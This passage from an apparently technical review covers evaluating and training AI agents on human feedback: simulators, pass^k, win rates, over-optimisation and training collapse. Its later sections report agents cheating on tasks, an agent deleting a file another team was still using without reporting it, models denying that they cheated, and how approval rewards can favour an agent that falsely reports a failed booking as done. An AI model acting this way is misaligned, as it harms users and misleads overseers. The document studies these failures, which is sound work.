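| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

The gain matters most to users because it includes the period when the agent is still learning. On office tasks, REINFORCE++ produced a better final agent but gave users slightly worse results during training. SRE avoided this, and on research tasks it came close to REINFORCE++'s final score after 500 pieces of feedback. It also beat a version of REINFORCE++ that made twice as many updates, so extra computation alone doesn't explain its lead. But CASCADE, which stores successful past cases without training, reached 45.6 on the new office tasks, only 1.2 points below SRE.

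Real feedback would be less regular than the simulated user's. In shorter experiments on the research tasks, Tan and colleagues removed half the feedback or made as much as 80% of it misleading. SRE still did better than the untrained agent and better than a version whose rubrics didn't use the feedback. SRE's rubrics are also based on the task itself, which probably limits the damage from a bad comment.

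The private attempts require copying the whole environment. This is easy for a folder of spreadsheets and possible for an airline's reservation database, but impossible for the customer. If the agent asked about the arrival time in a private attempt but had not in the original, a user simulator would have to answer.

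## Measuring whether people prefer the trained agent

A trained agent can improve on one measure and get worse on another, so any claim that people prefer it depends on how the developer measured preference. The common measures, ordered from furthest from real people to closest, are the training reward, scores from judges not used in training, task success, win rates from human raters, and A/B tests with users.

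### Training reward and separate judges

A rising training reward shows that the updates are working as designed, but not whether the agent serves people better or has only adapted to its judge and simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained an agent with a plain role-played user. The agent gained 20 points with that user, but people showed no preference for it over the untrained agent.

Testing with judges that were not used in training removes some of this doubt. Suh and colleagues trained with two open-weight judges, then tested on WildBench with a majority vote of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gains that depend on one judge's quirks should shrink under different judges, but biases that the judges share, such as favouring long answers, will remain.

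WildBench scores correlate closely (r² = 0.94) with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. That correlation is across many different models, so it is weaker evidence about two versions of the same model, which usually differ much less. WildBench also scores only a single reply to an existing conversation, so an agent gets no credit for an early question that would have led to a better result.

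### Task success over repeated attempts

τ-bench needs no judge, because a program checks the final database and the information the agent gave. But an average success rate doesn't show whether the agent handles the same request reliably. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

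pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of c. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Six successes in eight attempts give a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 54%, a pass^4 of 21% and a pass^8 of zero.

Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance on every task. Both succeed on 60% of single attempts (pass^1), but the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task (pass^8) averages 60% for the first agent and 1.7% for the second. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of τ-bench's tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. *CAST* (2026) also applies the measure to τ-trait, a version of τ-bench with more varied customer personas, to test whether an agent stays reliable when the customer's manner changes.

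Part of the variation between attempts comes from the simulated customer. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that developers can't make the customer's random choices repeat, so two tests of the same agent give different results. It therefore compares agents task by task. For example, if one agent succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, and another succeeds 95% and 25% of the time, the difference is five points on both tasks. Averaging these differences removes the noise caused by some tasks being much harder than others.

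The choice of simulator also affects the score. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. Across seven simulated customers, the average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. In 24.4% of successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its instructions.

The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This changed the success rate by about four points on average, but it saved the agent about one tool call per successful conversation. A program that rewards only the final result would score these conversations equally, even though the agent did less of the work in some of them. Jain and Sandhu measured whether the simulated customers followed instructions, not whether they behaved like real people.

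Real customers can also decide they no longer want what they came for. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the instructions in τ-bench have the simulated customer stop only once it has met its goal. A high pass^k is therefore no evidence that a pushy agent would keep its customers.

### Win rates from human raters

For a win rate p based on n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is approximately

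1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At a win rate of 50%, a 95% margin of error of two percentage points requires (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)², or about 2,400, comparisons. A margin of five points requires 384, and a margin of one point requires about 9,600. With a two-point margin, a measured win rate of 51% is compatible with no preference.

Choices by the same person are not independent. If each person makes m choices and the correlation between them is ρ, a total of n choices carries about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if 90 people make five choices each, with a correlation of 0.2, the 450 choices are equivalent to about 250 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4.6 points to 6.2. Suh and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly resampling whole conversations and measuring how much the win rate varied. Their margins were closer to four points, possibly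 because the choices were less correlated than in this example and because ties, which count as half a win, reduce the variation.

If a team compares 20 versions that are no better than the original, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better. The team should therefore use new raters to retest the version it selects.

A win rate directly measures preference, but not its strength. A rate of 58% could mean that most people slightly prefer the new agent, or that 58% like it and the rest strongly dislike it. Raters also judge only what they can see, so they may prefer a confident reply even if it gives the wrong fare.

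The format of the comparison can also hide the benefits of multi-turn training. In Suh and colleagues' study, both agents continued from whichever reply the participant picked, so if one agent asked a useful question, the other could use the answer too. The fine-tuned-user agent's lead still tended to grow in later turns, but separate conversations with each agent would test more fairly whether early questions improve later replies.

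### A/B tests and late harms

In an A/B test, users pursue their own goals and nobody has to ask them which reply they prefer. The usual result is the lift, the relative change in some outcome:

lift = (new average − old average) / old average.

If 40% of customers complete a booking with the old agent and 41% with the new one, the relative lift is 2.5%. With 10,000 customers in each group, the 95% margin on the one-point difference is about 1.4 points, so the lift is 2.5% plus or minus 3.4% and could easily be zero. With 100,000 in each group, the margin on the lift falls to about 1.1%, which makes the improvement in bookings clear but doesn't prove that customers are better off.

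A short test also misses harm that takes time to appear. Suppose the old agent books the wrong date for 1% of customers, the new agent does so for 2%, and each makes 10,000 bookings. If a tenth of the customers have flown by the end of a one-week test, about 10 of the old agent's customers and 20 of the new agent's will have discovered a mistake. That difference could be due to chance. Once all the customers have flown, the numbers are about 100 and 200, but by then the company may have released the new agent to everyone. Keeping a small random group of customers on the old agent for several months would reveal the difference.

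Nie and colleagues tracked engagement in A/B tests alongside human win rates and reward-model performance. Using several measures makes it more likely that one will reveal a flaw in another.

### τ-bench with 451 people

Most developers can't run an A/B test during research, so they rely on simulated users. Xuhui Zhou, Weiwei Sun and colleagues measured how far this can mislead them in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, first released in March 2026. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. After each conversation, the participant rated the agent on task success, efficiency, human-likeness and other qualities. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, including four that other teams had fine-tuned to imitate users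 or characters.

People wrote less than GPT-4o and revealed information more slowly. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't identify the order. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote polite, complete sentences and finished the same task in three turns. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

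The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people, but less often with all four fine-tuned models. Phan and colleagues later found a larger gap of about 20 points with commercial models. Their human figures match the earlier study's so closely that they appear to have reused its conversations. If so, the people talked to GPT-5.2 and the simulated customers to GPT-5.5, and part of the larger gap comes from the newer agent.

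### The User-Sim Index

The User-Sim Index summarises how closely a simulator resembles people. It is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- Style covers features such as message length and politeness.
- Information covers how much the customer reveals and how early.
- Clarification covers expressions of uncertainty and the customer's questions.
- Reactions cover frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
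- Outcomes compare the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers.
- Ratings compare the model's survey answers with people's.

Each of the first four scores averages several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The score for the share of short messages is only 7. For outcomes, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, average the absolute gaps in success rate, and subtract the result from 100. For ratings, they express the differences between the model's and people's answers as percentages of each scale, and subtract the average from 100.

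The table shows selected simulators. The row for people compares different groups of participants with one another.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
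| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 87.5 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators, and its largest shortfall was in style. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much older GPT-3.5-turbo at 62.1. The ranking did not depend much on the agent. When the researchers retested five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of GPT-5.2, the five stayed in nearly the same order.

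Telling a model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem either. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human share of 11%. But it also became too uncertain, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The average leaves out differences that matter to a developer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the second-lowest average among the commercial models, yet it reproduced the agent's success rates as closely as one group of people reproduced another's. A developer who only wants to estimate success rates might reasonably choose it over DeepSeek-V3.1. The reaction score also counts words of frustration anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

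A faulty simulator may also score high on the index. When Zhou and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, the behavioural part of the index detected none of them. It scored 0.55 at separating groups of normal users from groups told to approve broken work, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the users in this study were building things such as web apps and games, so the index may work better in the customer-service tasks it was designed for.

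### Ratings and rewards that disagree with people

A model that plays the customer may also have to rate the agent, and GPT-5.1's ratings were too generous. When GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations, its ratings were 1.11 points higher for human-likeness, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-point scale. But it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Training on such ratings would do little to make an agent more pleasant to deal with, because the simulated customer already rates it highly on this.

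τ-bench's own reward had only a weak relation to people's judgements. On a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, the association between the reward and people's verdicts on task success was 0.168. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. They considered 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

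When the program's scores and people's judgments differ, either may be wrong. Participants can't see the database, so they may be satisfied with an agent that says it has changed a flight but has changed the wrong one. The program gives a reward of 1 both for completing a booking and for correctly refusing a request, though these can feel very different to the customer. Later audits also found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and rewards. Developers need both measures because customers want the right ticket as well as a pleasant conversation.

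### Averages over different users

Real users also differ from one another. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026), people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through 18 τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white American speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

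The agent did better with Americans on the hardest tasks than simulation had predicted (30.8% instead of 0%) and worse on moderately easy ones (39.0% instead of 60%). Chance may explain part of this. The hardest tasks were those that GPT-4o had failed in all five simulated attempts, and an agent with a 15% chance of success would fail all five 44% of the time. GPT-4o's success rate on those tasks would probably have risen in a second simulated test too. This effect can't explain the difference between dialects, because the researchers assigned tasks at random from the same set. An agent's average win rate could rise even as it became worse for one of these groups, so developers should report results for each.

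### Two studies that seem to conflict

The four fine-tuned simulators scored poorly on the User-Sim Index, from 46.9 to 67.2. Yet Suh and colleagues trained their best writing agent with a fine-tuned simulator, which they built using the same method as UserLM and the same kind of WildChat messages.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. A τ-bench customer has to keep track of names, order numbers and conditions from detailed instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and it put 4.8 such names or numbers in each message, compared with 2.6 for people. The Sim2Real researchers attribute the fine-tuned models' low success rates to difficulty following complex instructions. In the writing experiment, the simulator needed only a short statement of the user's goal. CoSER-8B, the highest-scoring of the four, was trained on characters from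 literature, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of training on users' messages.

Model size is a weaker explanation. Suh and colleagues' main simulator had 14 billion parameters, compared with UserLM's 8 billion, but Suh and colleagues also trained an almost equally good agent with a 7-billion-parameter version. On τ-bench, the prompted Qwen2.5-7B also scored 7.5 points higher than UserLM-8B despite being slightly smaller. A larger fine-tuned model might still handle long instructions better.

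The index measures how closely a simulator resembles people, while Suh and colleagues measured how well an agent performed after training with the simulator. They also compared nine measures of resemblance with their WildBench results. Simulators that matched people's message lengths and meaning, and stopped when people would, generally trained better agents. Matching word length or capitalisation made no clear difference. Prompted simulators almost never ended a conversation themselves, a fault that the index doesn't measure. Suh and colleagues' simulator never had to give ratings, but leaving ratings out of the index doesn't resolve the conflict, because UserLM-8B would still score lower, averaging 60.9 on the other five parts against 76.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

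Newer models show that fine-tuned simulators can score well. *OdysSim* (2026) describes simulators trained on 62 datasets with about 10 billion tokens. Phan and colleagues tested its 8-billion-parameter version on the index without the ratings, and it scored 80.4. Their own MIMESIS-9B scored 80.2, GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 and people scored 91.8. The possible mismatch between agents may affect the outcome part of these scores. Training with MIMESIS also produced a better agent than training with GPT-5.5, but that agent was tested only with simulated users.

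To settle the question, researchers could train agents for both customer service and writing, changing only the simulator and keeping the same starting model and the same reward for each task. The simulators would include prompted and fine-tuned versions of one base model and a newer simulator that scores well on the index. Real users would then try the agents without knowing which was which. If the index predicted the best agent in customer service but not in writing, the conflict would come from the tasks. If it failed in both, it would be a poor guide for choosing a training simulator. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in task success from 64% to 69% would take about 1,400 conversations with each agent.

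### A minimum set of checks

A developer who claims that training made an agent better aligned should do at least the following:

1. Compare the trained agent with the model it started from, using the same instructions and tools.
2. Test it with judges and simulated users that played no part in training, and check the simulated users against real conversations.
3. Run each task several times, report pass^k as well as the average, and compare the agents task by task.
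4. Have real people hold whole conversations with each agent without knowing which is which. Choose the number of participants in advance, calculate the margin of error by person, and report results for different groups of users.
5. Count harm and broken rules separately, because agents trained for points in text games often scored higher while doing more harm.
6. If the agent already has users, run an A/B test on an outcome that training did not reward, and keep some users on the old agent for months.

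A team that has tested its agent only with language models can claim that those models prefer it, but not that people do.

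## Over-optimised rewards, prompt overfitting and training collapse

An agent can get worse while its training reward is still rising, as version 12 of Meta's chat model did. Developers therefore need checks like these during training as well as at the end. Training can also go wrong when the reward is correct, because the agent may start to depend on one wording of its instructions or stop responding to the task it is given.

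### When a higher score stops helping

Over-optimisation is training past the point where raising the reward-model score still serves people better. Finding that point takes a very large number of human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from most of those labels. PPO then trained a policy on a proxy's scores, and the gold model's scores served as the measure of how good the replies were.

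The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they shrink and reverse. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α/β is 3, the peak is at e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gold score is 0.65 at d = 4, 0.74 at the peak and 0.62 at d = 12. It returns to zero at about d = 20.

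Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true quality and random error, with equal variance. A reply that scores two points above average will then be, on average, only one point better than average, because part of its lead is luck. This halves the gain but doesn't turn it into a loss. A loss requires the proxy to be systematically wrong about unfamiliar replies. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think such errors are mainly responsible for β. The needless goodbyes that Meta's assistant learned probably had a similar cause.

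Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. But the researchers warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formula may fail for policies that can.

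These results are now mainly of historical interest because the experiments used GPT-3 models and single replies, but the formula has also fitted some later results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

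### How much training the data can support

A reward model that has learned from more comparisons should tolerate more training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on how much more. If the true quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain from training is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

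K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

In the most favourable case, p = 1, 3,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 8.7 and 300,000 support about 13.3. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 24%. The experiments used a language model in place of people, as the 2022 experiments did. This gold model had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs, which were used to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

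Developers can't simply reuse divergence limits from best-of-n sampling in a reinforcement-learning run. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Choosing the best of 64 replies, as WebGPT did, produces a KL divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2.

The divergence of a whole conversation is the sum of the divergences of the agent's turns, so a limit of 13 spread evenly over ten turns would allow 1.3 per turn. Both studies dealt with single replies, so they don't show whether the same formulas hold for an agent whose early actions change what it sees later.

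### Stopping early and refreshing the reward

A KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked no better than stopping early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score without measurably raising the gold score. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings. A developer can get similar protection by saving the model at regular intervals, asking people to compare the saved versions and keeping the best one.

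KL penalties have some theoretical support. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding one to an online preference-training method guarantees convergence to the best policy for the method's objective. However, the penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one, and the proof covers only a simplified kind of policy. It also does not show that the objective matches what people want.

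Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes deals more directly with the cause. If a developer divides training into k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the example above, four stages would raise the gold score at d = 7.4 from 0.74 to about 1.76. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each stage add up. Gao and colleagues derived the benefit but did not test it. At Meta, new comparisons restored the accuracy of outdated reward models, which supports part of the reasoning. The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved doesn't rule out such a gain, because their theory assumes that the results of earlier comparisons don't affect the choice of pairs.

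Using several reward models can help if they make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation. But the models may also make the same mistakes, as Meta's two reward models did with version 12.

### Success that depends on the wording

An agent can also overfit to the format of its instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Flan-T5 models with 78 million and 780 million parameters and a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion. The environments were BabyAI-Text and TWC-Medium, a text game in which the agent puts household objects where they belong.

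The researchers wrote four versions of the prompt with the same information. One listed the possible actions, the goal, what the agent could see and what it was carrying, in that order. The others changed the order, put tags around each part, or put everything into a paragraph of prose.

After training on only the first version of the prompt, both Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of TWC-Medium episodes that used it, and GPT-Neo in about 85%. Switching to another version reduced success by roughly 30% in the worst cases. With the tagged prompt, the 780-million-parameter model at one point alternated between two useless actions four times before continuing with the task. Larger models had the same problem. A 7-billion-parameter Llama succeeded in 90% of episodes with the training prompt and 72% to 79% with the others.

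The models' internal representations help explain the drop. In the smallest model, two different situations described in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. The same situation in two different formats had a similarity of only 0.38. Training on either one format or all four barely changed these figures.

### Teaching the agent to ignore the format

Aissi and colleagues therefore added a contrastive loss to PPO. It trains the model to represent two descriptions of the same situation more similarly than descriptions of different situations. PPO still uses only one prompt format, but the contrastive loss also uses the other three. The table shows the average success rate of the Flan-T5 models across all four formats.

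| Model and environment | Before training | PPO with one format | PPO with four formats | PPO with one format and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 million, TWC-Medium | 28% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| 780 million, TWC-Medium | 38% | 83% | 87% | 89% |
| 78 million, BabyAI-Text | 25% | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| 780 million, BabyAI-Text | 41% | 63% | 85% | 82% |

Training on four prompt formats gave much of the benefit, and the contrastive loss usually added a little more. Its advantage was larger in TWC-Medium with a fifth format that neither method had used in training. With that format, the two Flan-T5 models and GPT-Neo succeeded in 92%, 86% and 76% of episodes with the contrastive loss, compared with 77%, 80% and 66% after training on four formats. The remedy was less reliable in BabyAI-Text, where GPT-Neo still did worse with the prose version.

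All the rewards came from completing tasks, so errors in a reward model can't have caused the overfitting. An agent trained on human preferences could have the same problem, and its reward model could also overfit to the format of its training conversations, though the experiment didn't test this. For a booking agent, the risk is probably greatest in the parts of the prompt that stay the same throughout training, such as the airline's rules and the tool descriptions. A developer can reword these parts without changing their meaning and check whether task success and human win rates drop.

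### The Echo Trap

Training sometimes breaks down altogether. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with PPO and GRPO on a choice between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, FrozenLake and WebShop. In the gambling task and Sokoban, success improved at first and then collapsed. They call this the Echo Trap because the agent keeps repeating reasoning that once earned a reward.

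In the gambling task, one option, Phoenix, always gave a reward of 0.15, while the other, Dragon, had a 25% chance of giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model speculated about what the two names might suggest about the rewards. By step 150, it wrote almost the same sentence every time, saying it intended to choose Dragon. That choice was correct, since Dragon's average reward was 0.25, but the model no longer gave a reason for it.

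The spread of rewards often shrank before the collapse. With PPO on FrozenLake, the standard deviation of rewards fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban, both fell at around step 10, so there was no advance warning. The spread also shrinks when an agent has mastered its tasks, so a developer should check the success rate and read some outputs before stopping training.

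A later sign of collapse was a sudden jump in the size of the gradient, which determines how far an update moves the weights. The jump came at step 90 in FrozenLake, 110 in Sokoban and 170 in the gambling task, and training was unlikely to recover afterwards.

*RAGEN* delayed collapse by training only on the tasks where repeated attempts earned the most varied rewards. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most varied rewards extended stable training from about 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented collapse during the experiment. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty and raising PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 also helped. Agents learned faster from fresh trajectories than when each batch was reused for five or ten updates.

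Stable training did not guarantee a good agent. The improved method reached 20.3% success in Sokoban, while a model trained to imitate solutions from a search program reached 74.6%.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

Many developers measure entropy, the variety in a model's output, to detect collapse. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that this measure can miss a failure they call template collapse. A booking agent with this fault might write a different fluent paragraph about checking the fare rules on every attempt, but never mention the route or the customer's problem.

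The researchers separate the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z), into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

H(Z | X), which entropy monitors usually measure, is how much the reasoning varies between attempts at the same task. I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much the reasoning depends on the task. To estimate it, the researchers calculated the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch, then checked whether the correct prompt gave the highest one. With 64 prompts, the correct prompt would do so 1.6% of the time if the reasoning were unrelated to the task.

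This measure fell before success did, while entropy stayed high. Across training runs, a related estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 is useful as a warning but too weak to predict how a particular run will end.

*RAGEN-2* traces the problem to tasks on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. The agent learns little from these tasks, but the KL penalty and a commonly used bonus for varied output still change the model. Both change it in much the same way whatever the task, so over many updates they can erase the differences between its responses to different tasks.

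The remedy is again to favour tasks with varied rewards, this time by keeping those with the highest reward variance until they account for 90% of the total. If eight tasks have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the total is 10 and the method keeps the first three. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake. With GRPO, it raised the Sokoban rate by 9 points but lowered the FrozenLake rate by 3.

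In a separate test, the researchers trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the tasks. The agent trained on the tasks with the most varied rewards succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the one trained on the least varied. This is fairly direct evidence that reward variance affects learning.

Filtering may work less well with human preferences. In a version of FrozenLake where moves were almost entirely random, filtering lost its advantage because the variation in reward no longer reflected what the agent had done. An inconsistent judge could cause the same problem by giving different scores to equally good replies. Scoring some replies several times would show how much of the variation is noise.

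The *RAGEN* results also seem to conflict with the advice to limit KL divergence. The rewards probably explain the difference, because programs scored these games and there was no reward model whose errors a drifting policy could exploit. A developer who removes the KL penalty from preference training needs another safeguard, such as regular human comparisons and a rule for when to stop.

### Warning signs and remedies

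| Failure | Warning sign | Usual remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | The training reward rises while human win rates or separate judges' scores stall or fall | KL limit or early stopping | Moderate: both limited the damage in Gao and colleagues' experiments, with a language model in place of people |
| Over-optimisation | The reward model becomes less accurate on new conversations | New human comparisons | Good for restoring accuracy at Meta, but the predicted gain in true reward is untested |
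| Over-optimisation | Reward models disagree about the newest replies | Several reward models | Mixed: earlier studies found a benefit, but two models missed the fault in version 12 |
| Prompt overfitting | Success falls when the developer rewords the instructions | Varied prompts, possibly with a contrastive loss | Good in two text games with small models, untested with preference rewards |
| Echo Trap | Outputs repeat and the spread of rewards shrinks, followed by a jump in the gradient | Tasks with more varied rewards, fresh trajectories | Good in small games, weaker with GRPO than with PPO |
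| Template collapse | The reasoning no longer reveals which task it belongs to | Tasks with more varied rewards | Good on average across several task types, but weak when rewards are noisy |
| Loopholes in the reward | A behaviour suddenly becomes more or less common, as with Composer's clarifying questions | Monitoring and a corrected reward | Cursor reports that its fix stabilised the editing rate, without giving detailed results |

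### Cheating by current agents

Reward hacking is still common in some of the latest agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still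 using and finished without reporting this.

Small differences between these rates may depend on the choice of scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The gap between 4% and more than 50% is too large to explain this way.

The rates don't show that training on human preferences caused the cheating, because the models also differ in their original training data, programmed rewards and safeguards. To isolate the effect of preference training, a developer would have to run the same scenarios on one model before and after that training.

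A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee honest behaviour elsewhere either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked.

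## Sycophancy, deception and manipulation learned from feedback

An agent whose reward depends on a person's approval can gain by influencing that person, just as an agent rewarded by a program can cheat by exploiting the program. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. Deception means giving them a false belief, and manipulation means steering their choices in ways that bypass their judgement.

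### How approval can reward a lie

A customer who rates a booking agent at the end of a conversation is rating what they believe has happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express this as a difference between two averages. In simplified form,

rating = Σ b(s) · U(s), benefit = Σ P(s) · U(s).

U(s) is the value of outcome s to the customer, b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to s after the conversation, and P(s) is its real probability. The agent can raise the rating by bringing about better outcomes or by changing the customer's beliefs, b.

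Suppose a ticket is worth 10 to the customer and the reservation system has just failed. If the agent reports the failure, b and P are both zero for the ticket and the rating is 0. If the agent says the booking went through and the customer is 90% sure of it, the rating is 9, although there is no ticket. Training makes the higher-rated message more probable, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

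An agent can learn sycophancy, deception or manipulation from feedback only if people sometimes approve of things that don't serve them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why they might. People may rate a reply before its consequences appear, may be unable to see what the agent did, or may prefer validation to good advice. A few may reward harmful behaviour on purpose. The agent also has to produce the bad behaviour occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce, and the other parts of the reward must not outweigh the gain from approval. To exploit only some users, the agent needs clues about who they are.

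### When training makes agreement more common

For sycophancy, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the condition exactly. Suppose a user states a false belief and the initial model agrees with probability p. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy then agrees with probability

p′ = p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀),

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies and m₀ is the same average over replies that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, agreeing replies always score one point higher and β is 1, agreement rises to 54%.

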